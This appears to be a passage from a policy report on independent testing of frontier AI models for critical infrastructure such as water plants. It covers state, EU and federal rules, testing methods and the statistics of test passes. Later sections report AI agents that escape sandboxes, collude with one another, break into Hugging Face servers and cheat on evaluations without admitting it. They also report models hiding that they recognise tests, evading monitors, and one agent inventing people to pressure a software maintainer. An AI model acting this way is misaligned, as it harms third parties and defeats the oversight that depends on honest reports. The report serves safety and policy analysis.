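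The case for SB 53 is that regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk controls, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to check what they say. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules. The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without people who can examine a model, state officials can see from a company's framework whether it has described its tests, but they have little way to judge whether the tests were any good.

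Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that are meant to help with this. One, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. They appear to be SB 813 and AB 1405. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan amended those two bills in June so that they would work together.

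Both laws concern outside evaluators, but neither requires developers to hire them, so a developer can still release a model in California without an outside evaluation. The laws also place no new duty on a utility that buys AI for a treatment plant. They might still change what counts as a respectable evaluation, since customers could ask a developer that advertises an outside review whether the reviewer is on the state's list and meets the state's standards.

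According to Jefferson Public Radio, Newsom also appointed a group of experts to report in November on two further steps. One would require evaluators to be embedded in the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and the other would set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. Embedding evaluators would be a much larger change than the September laws. They could see a model while it was still in training, months before there was any release to report on, but might find it harder to stay independent of the people they work alongside.

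Virginia has gone less far than California. Its recent law on independent verification organisations only requires state officials to study whether a scheme would be feasible.

New York has instead set up its own tester. In November 2026 Hochul launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the country's first state-run AI testing programme. More than 80 scientists will contribute to a new centre at Binghamton University, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. Developers neither choose nor pay these testers, so the testing is more independent than the Illinois audit. However, the centre can study only what companies make public. The RAISE Act will force them to publish more from January, but it will not give the centre access to unreleased models.

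### Massachusetts: an evaluation every 120 days

Section 164 of S. 3228, an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed on July 24, would require outsiders to examine the models themselves. The version that the Senate's budget committee approved on July 16 would only have set up a commission to consider outside auditors, according to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. During the floor debate a week later, Senator Michael Rush offered an amendment to make outside review compulsory, and the Senate included it in the bill.

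The amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois and a separate "independent evaluation" of each kind of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

1. The developer publishes a risk report and updates it at least every 180 days. The report covers the models it has released, and any model it uses internally that is materially more capable than those.
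2. Within 30 days of each report, the developer engages at least one outside evaluator, who must certify independence in writing to the developer and the attorney general.
3. The evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable models, unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other materials reasonably needed for the work. The developer must give reasonable answers to relevant questions, but may restrict copying and note-taking or insist that the work happen on its premises.
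4. The evaluator assesses what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. The evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and say whether the developer's risk report is complete and well reasoned.
5. The evaluator publishes a version of the findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer.

The Massachusetts rule would be considerably stronger than Illinois's. An evaluator who thought a developer had set its danger threshold too high could say so publicly, whereas an Illinois auditor would only have to check whether the developer had kept to its threshold. Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The rule would therefore work mainly through publicity and how customers, insurers and other governments responded to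 the reports.

The amendment does not require developers to have a model evaluated before releasing it. A developer could finish one evaluation on May 1, release a new model on May 2 and have until late August to complete the next evaluation. Outside evaluators would still examine some models before release, because they would have access to the most capable models a company was using internally. If a company used a new model in-house for six months before selling it, at least one evaluation would normally fall within that time.

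OpenAI, the company most opposed to the rule, argues mainly that the reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is fair about the amount of work involved but less convincing about delay, since the amendment lets a developer release a model between evaluations. Any delay would have to be indirect, for instance if the same staff had to answer an evaluator's questions and prepare a launch.

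OpenAI and Google oppose the rule, while Anthropic and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project support it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI has asked Massachusetts to consider an Illinois-style audit instead. Its complaint about having to satisfy different reviewers in each state is reasonable, but one strong evaluation could serve several states if their laws recognised it.

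The evaluations would cover the same kind of catastrophe as the Illinois law, but the amendment would also have the attorney general explore whether licensed evaluators could check models against standards for preventing non-catastrophic injuries and property damage. Those standards might one day cover harm from a bad chlorine dose.

Whether any of this becomes law depends on six legislators. The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 on July 8 with no frontier-AI rules in it, and on July 30 the two chambers appointed three negotiators each. One of the Senate's negotiators, Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the bill was still in negotiation on December 3, when the lead House negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12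 of the bills then in conference. Senator Michael Rodrigues, the budget committee's chair, was more optimistic. If the chambers have not passed a common text by the end of January 5, the bill's supporters will have to start again.

Even if the negotiations succeed, Governor Maura Healey could still veto these rules. She left them out of her original proposal, and MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) explains that she can veto individual sections because the bill authorises spending. The negotiators would also have to revisit the dates. For companies that already qualify, the amendment starts the audits and evaluations on January 1, 2027, four days before the session ends. But it gives those companies up to 180 days after the act takes effect to publish a first risk report, so an evaluator could have to review a report that does not exist yet.

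### The European Union: high-risk systems, assessed by their suppliers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals directly with AI installed in infrastructure, which the American state laws barely address. The list of "high-risk" uses in its Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry is narrower than the American idea of critical infrastructure. It leaves out payments, for example, and most hospital AI comes under the Act, if at all, through the separate rules for medical devices.

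A "safety component" is one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An AI system that shut a valve when chlorine reached a dangerous level would clearly qualify. A system that chose the normal daily dose probably would too, because a bad error could hurt people. But a supplier might argue that dosing is part of running the plant, and the preamble describes infrastructure safety components as things a plant does not need in order to function. The entry would not cover the utility's billing software.

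The supplier of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must test it before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack, keep logs, and allow people to oversee it. Under Article 43, the supplier of an infrastructure system checks its own compliance with these requirements. It reviews its quality controls, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documents describe. It can then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, the label that lets a product be sold across the EU. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

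The EU rule is compulsory, applies before the system goes on the market, and covers infrastructure, but the tester is not independent. The EU does use outside assessors for some other systems. A supplier of remote biometric identification, such as a system that recognises faces in a crowd, must go to a "notified body", a private assessor designated by a national government, unless it fully applies recognised European standards or specifications. Article 43 also lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new act of parliament, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. European legislators evidently thought independent assessment might be needed later and were unsure who would provide it.

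Even an outside assessor would examine the AI system as a product, not how it works in a particular plant. A utility that buys a system with a CE mark must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and monitor its performance, but Article 43 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to repeat the test on the utility's own pumps and controllers.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III, but amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to December 2, 2027. The amendments also moved the date for AI built into separately regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, to August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow were not ready. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin will be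 exempt until their design changes significantly, which matters because equipment in this sector can stay in service for decades.

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. This category normally begins at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks of the kind that California, New York and Illinois require. The European code takes a similar approach but goes further than those states on outside testing.

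Developers that sign the code agree to assess a model's risks before it goes on the EU market, both by testing it themselves and by having qualified independent evaluators examine it. These risks include large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code, or if it searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

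But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can try to show that it meets them in another way. The exceptions also leave a good deal to the developer's judgement, especially whether a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to check such judgements by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do it, and it can restrict a model or fine its developer. It will usually use these powers on a model that is already on sale.

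### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

The federal government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under agreements with developers but cannot require them to hand over a model. Its work focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

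Hatheway doubts that this is independent testing, partly because CAISI describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government. The objection has some force because CAISI needs developers' consent to see anything before release, and so may hesitate to publish a finding that would make a company less willing to cooperate next time. But CAISI does not depend on developers' fees, so it has less financial reason to please them than a private laboratory does.

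President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up another voluntary route, which gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Because the order does not allow compulsory licensing, officials who find something alarming can warn the company and prepare defences but cannot stop the release. A month earlier, Hatheway had objected that a review with no consequences would not be meaningful oversight. For infrastructure, that objection somewhat understates the value of such a review. If officials learned that a forthcoming model could break into a common type of pump controller, 30 days would be enough to warn many utilities and perhaps to get some of the controllers off the public internet, even if the model came out on schedule.

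The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, after that summer's incidents with AI agents. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

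The Accord's deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, before an auditor has examined anything. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the White House but no law. The deadlines also cover a company's controls in general and don't require an auditor to approve a particular model before release.

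The Accord could still matter, because it brings audits forward by a year. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins in 2028, and the auditors hired under the Accord could carry one out. The Accord also covers companies that might otherwise avoid outside review for longer, including Meta, which stayed out of the European code. Its effect depends largely on whether the January standards require evidence from the models themselves or only paperwork about how each company is organised.

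### How the existing rules compare

In this table, "before release" means that the outside review, or the supplier's own assessment if there is no outside reviewer, must happen before the AI is released. "Through catastrophic risk" means that a rule covers infrastructure only if a model could cause a disaster large enough to meet the legal definition.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Compulsory | Independent reviewer | Before release | Tied to infrastructure |
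|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes, though the developer hires the auditor | No | Through catastrophic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | No outside review; developer reports by release | Through catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | No outside review | Through catastrophic risk |
| California's September 2026 laws | Signed | Not for developers | Yes, where a developer hires one | No | No |
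| New York's testing centre | Launched | No | Yes; state-run | No | No |
| Massachusetts Section 164 | In conference until January 5, 2027 | Yes | Yes, though the developer normally pays | No, though some models might be examined early | Through catastrophic risk |
| EU high-risk rules | Start December 2, 2027 | Yes | No; the supplier assesses itself | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | In use by signatories | No | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes | Partly, through cyberattacks |
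| CAISI agreements and the June order | In operation | No | Yes; government | Possible, if the developer agrees | Through cyber threats |
| White House Accord | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | No | Yes, though the company hires the auditor | No | No |

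## What has to be tested, when, and what can a test show?

Most of the American proposals call for testing a model, but a water plant runs a product that a supplier has built around a model. The product is connected to the plant's own pumps and sensors, and the staff on shift monitor it. A model can therefore pass its test and still fail in the control room. Test results also go out of date as models, products and plants change. Even a recent test with no failures supports a narrower conclusion than most people would draw from it.

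### The model, the product and the site

Suppose a supplier sells water utilities an AI agent that reads a plant's sensors, works out how much chlorine the water needs and changes the pump settings. The supplier built the agent on a general-purpose model rented from a frontier developer.

A tester who examines the model looks at what it can do for any user: whether it gets basic water chemistry right, whether it follows instructions an outsider has hidden in a document, and whether it would help someone break into a utility. The dosing agent may not exist yet, in which case the tester cannot examine it.

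A tester who examines the product also sees what the supplier has added, such as written instructions, a maximum dose and an alarm. The tester can disconnect a sensor in a simulated plant and watch how the agent responds, although the simulation reflects only the supplier's idea of a typical plant.

A small town then installs the agent, which has passed both tests. The supplier designed it to ask for approval before any large change, but the town has only one person on the night shift, so the installer lets it act alone after ten o'clock. The town's chlorine sensor is also further down the pipe than the supplier assumed, so each reading is of water the agent treated forty minutes earlier. One night the agent gets a low reading and raises the dose. The next readings are still low, so it keeps raising the dose. A limit on the dose should stop it, but someone raised the limit during an algae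 bloom and never lowered it. An alarm goes off, but the person on shift has heard dozens of false alarms that month and finishes checking the filters first. They then have to look up how to take over, because nobody has dosed the plant by hand for two years.

The model and the product still work as they did when they passed their tests. The problems came from permissions, a sensor's position, staff habits and a neglected fallback, and only a test at that plant could have covered them. Such a test can be modest, with the utility checking who can change the dose and by how much, timing the delay between pump and sensor, and having every shift practise manual control. Even the EU's high-risk rules do not require a test at the site.

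Measurements from 2026 show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the software and instructions it runs with. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models attack computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the company ran the models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated third parties, outside its assigned task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the behaviour fell substantially once researchers said explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. A supplier or utility could quickly add or delete such an instruction.

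A test of the bare model can make a product look more dangerous than it is. It can also make the product look safer than it is, because the model doesn't control equipment such as pumps during the test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm from a wrong action grows with an agent's access and the stakes of the setting. Defensive features can also do damage. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in industrial plants and hospitals can be as disruptive as the attack. For example, a dosing agent that stopped the pumps whenever it suspected an intrusion would give attackers an easy way to cut off the water.

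The US Department of Energy has a tool called Stormbreaker that comes close to testing a configured system. A utility can use it to change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the connected tools, and measure the effect, or to make a scenario harder until the model fails. The department says utilities can use its Mjölnir testbed to compare how well different models resist manipulation and whether they leak sensitive data. Both could help a utility choose a model and set it up, but someone would still have to inspect the plant in person.

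### When the duty to test should begin

Most proposals make testing mandatory starting at a model's first release. That is the last chance to examine a model before outsiders can use it, but some models are never released. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

A rule triggered by internal use would have covered it, though the rule would need to define when use begins. The agents first improvised messages to one another on May 12, during a training run, according to OpenAI's technical report. A testing duty that began when OpenAI finished the model would have come too late to catch those messages.

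An update should trigger a new test, because a model can keep its name while its abilities change. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10. The Cooling Tower result matters more to a utility. It is also better evidence that the model changed, because the difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be luck. A law that defined a "substantial" modification by its measured effect would need far more than ten runs.

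The dosing agent's supplier may also update it to a newer model overnight, leaving the utility with a different system from the one it tested. The utility could insist on keeping the old version until it has repeated its checks, but it might then have to wait for security fixes too.

Only a test required at installation catches mistakes like the town's misplaced sensor. This requirement puts work on thousands of small operators that have no AI staff, which is a good reason to keep the site test short.

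A 30-day review would be hard to sustain when developers release models frequently. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in about September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Reviewing each for 30 days would have taken 90 days in a period of roughly four months. If every review had needed a second 30 days, as Gottheimer's bill would allow, they would have taken 180 days in total and overlapped. These figures cover only one developer and exclude smaller updates between the named versions.

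Actual reviews can be much shorter. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before the launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days were enough because AISI had already spent five months building the test, so a 30-day review can normally use only tests prepared earlier. A regulator could run a short standard set of tests on every update and save the full review for versions whose results rise sharply, but this would miss a new ability that the standard set did not measure.

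### How testers work

In a capability evaluation, the tester gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. The commercial evaluator Irregular, for example, has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent, respectively.

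A score like this is meaningful only if the model did the task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. Models looked up answers online, probed the scoring software or guessed. When researchers asked, the models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so someone has to read the records of the runs as well as the scores.

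Red-teamers testing the dosing agent might plant a maintenance note with a hidden instruction to ignore the chlorine sensor. They would try many wordings, because safeguards that block one may let another through.

To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network with weaknesses to find. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, which a real intruder may face. Most ranges imitate office networks, but some include industrial controls. Two examples are Cooling Tower and a commercial range described in Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range* (2026).

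These methods mostly address attacks. To find out whether the dosing agent gives good doses, a tester can connect it to a plant simulator, software that calculates how the water would respond to each change. The tester can simulate a year of operation in an afternoon, including a flood, a failed pump and a stuck sensor. The runaway dose would appear quickly if the simulator included the town's forty-minute delay, but the agent would pass if the simulator assumed a five-minute delay, as the supplier did.

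In advisory mode, the agent runs in the real plant but can only recommend a dose, while staff set the pumps themselves and record where they disagree. This is the safest way to try an agent on real data, but a three-month trial in spring shows little about how the agent would handle summer algae. Advisory mode can also miss faults that arise when the agent reacts to the results of its own actions. In the town's case, staff would probably have paused before raising the dose a third time, and the trial would have recorded one odd recommendation instead of an overdose. An operator therefore needs both methods, plus a period in which the agent can make only small changes.

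### The British network tests of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The tests were voluntary and independent, and at least the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place before release. The tests did not directly involve infrastructure, since the range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research.

AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The simulated company has separate office, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The builders did not plant a way in. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research network's administrator password. It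 received this objective but no hints. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all runs took place without internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not observed in earlier ranges. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027.

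Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections for passwords, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. The network had automatic defences but no security staff. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal servers that should have been harder to access. On the other hand, the models might have done better with human help, larger budgets or better tools, and AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what they can do.

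Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the tests do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, and he expected open models to have similar abilities during 2027. For a water utility, the tests are good evidence that its office computers face a stronger threat, but they do not show whether a model could get from those computers to the pumps.

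GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest range in every completed run but solved none of the "Elite" challenges, Irregular's top tier. The two testers set different tasks, so their results do not conflict, but a law that blocked any model able to beat "the hardest available test" would block GPT-6 Astra if AISI ran the test and not if Irregular did.

### What a pass proves

Showing that a model can do something dangerous is easier than showing that it cannot. One verified success is enough to show that it can. Repeated failures only put an upper bound on how often the model is likely to succeed, and that bound depends on the number of attempts.

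Suppose a system fails dangerously with probability *p* on each run, regardless of the outcomes of other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a dangerous failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

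If a system completes 300 test runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. With only 12 runs, the upper bound is about 22 per cent, so a model that failed Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 might still break in about one time in five.

A frontier developer could afford to run a single test 30,000 times, but doing so would take up most of a 30-day review. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 would cost about $5 million. The 30,000 runs would take about 460,000 hours in total, or 19 days with a thousand copies running at once.

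The dosing agent needs a tighter bound because it acts so often. If it sets the dose every 15 minutes, it makes about 35,000 decisions a year. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean three or four dangerous decisions a year at each plant, which alarms and staff would have to catch.

A year of decisions in advisory mode, one every 15 minutes, cannot replace the 30,000 runs because the decisions are not independent. The weather, the source water and the sensor faults are much the same from one decision to the next, so the hundreds of decisions made in a dry week may provide little more evidence than one. Identical products also do not fail independently. If 500 towns install the same agent and a software update introduces a fault, all 500 may have the fault on the same night.

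The 3/*n* rule does not hold against an attacker, because it assumes that the conditions in use resemble a random draw from the conditions in the test, and an attacker looks for the rare input that works. Suppose that a hidden instruction has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the dosing agent. A tester who tried 300 such instructions would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who tried another 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and could then use it every time. If the product is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and search in private.

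A pass means that a particular version, with particular tools and a particular budget, did not fail on the tester's tasks. More runs under more varied conditions make a pass stronger evidence against ordinary faults. To test resistance to attacks, the tester also has to try at least as hard as the attackers will. Even then, the plant needs physical limits that work when the software fails.

### Models that recognise a test

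Testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption has become harder to defend because models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

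Testers cannot rely on a model to disclose that it has recognised a test. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Other models do voice suspicion, more often in tests than in real use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions examined.

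Researchers have less evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's conduct because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The finding and the evaluator's decision can both be reasonable, because a small average effect is reassuring about most tests, but an evaluator who has to sign a statement about one model needs to know that the model is not an exception. Test results could be wrong in either direction, since a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real.

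This is another reason to test the dosing agent in advisory mode. The agent might recognize a simulator from readings that are too regular or a plant with no name. An advisory trial uses real water, sensors and staff, so it gives the agent far fewer such clues. Developers cannot test hacking ability this way, because nobody should let a model attack a real utility. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models for this reason.

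### The danger of running the test

A hacking test is dangerous because the tester removes the model's safeguards and tells it to attack something. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that downloaded software packages and could reach the internet.

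Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up. Agents that were stuck found flaws in the shared service, used it to message one another and get onto the internet, and looked for answers. According to OpenAI, between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold solutions, and ran code on 41 of its production servers. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many of the agents already had the hidden code and were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

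The break-in also shows that the independence assumption can easily fail. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole evaluation. Counting their attempts as 1,200 independent runs would therefore have been a serious mistake.

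OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to the evaluation but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The shared service crashed on July 4, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders closed the holes they knew about and let the hacking evaluations resume on July 7. The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these evaluations. It believes the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

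Independent testers can make similar mistakes. Later that month, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm. A law that sent every frontier model to outside testers would create more places where this could happen.

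A mandate would therefore need rules for the tests as well as for the models. The first rules would isolate each test run, with no internet access without a specific justification, no shared service that offers an indirect route out, and no way to exchange messages with other runs. OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping but independent controls, so that one unknown flaw cannot break the isolation.

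Someone also has to watch the test as it runs and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The NCSC said detection after the fact would not be enough. Live monitors also miss things, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties they depend on are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of the escapes Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only the model's actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Monitoring is still worth requiring in addition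 to isolation.

Impossible or misconfigured tasks contributed to both July incidents, so testers should check the tasks, confirm that each has a solution, and give the agent an acceptable way to stop. The rules should require testers to keep full records of any incident and warn anyone affected. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

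These precautions take time and money. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and a small testing firm might need longer. The precautions can also make a test less realistic, since a model without internet access cannot download the tools that a real attacker would use. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI accepted that limitation for Zero Energy, ran it offline and monitored the models separately. AISI's reviewers still missed the router mistake that gave the models extra access inside the range. A mandate could reduce the chance of a similar mistake in the barrier around the range by requiring a separate team to attack that barrier before any model is put inside.

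## Who can serve as an independent tester?

No existing organisation has everything the job requires. A tester needs specialists in frontier models, whom AI companies also want to hire, and engineers who know how pumps and power equipment behave. Some evidence about attacks on infrastructure is classified, so part of the work requires security clearances. The tester also needs enough staff to keep up with new releases and enough independence from the AI industry to report unfavourable results.

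### Government testers

CAISI is the obvious American candidate because it already tests frontier models. Its 2026 agreements with developers cover testing before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people widely regard CAISI's small staff as some of the best technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

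CAISI's main weakness is that it is small. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, and a government loan brings its budget to about $15 million. IFP, a think tank, considers this too little for the work the administration has assigned it. Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. That difference is to be expected given the two budgets, though CAISI may have reported some findings privately.

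Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year and leave testing voluntary. He thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in July that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. People qualified to test models can easily earn more at a company, so Kratsios wants to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

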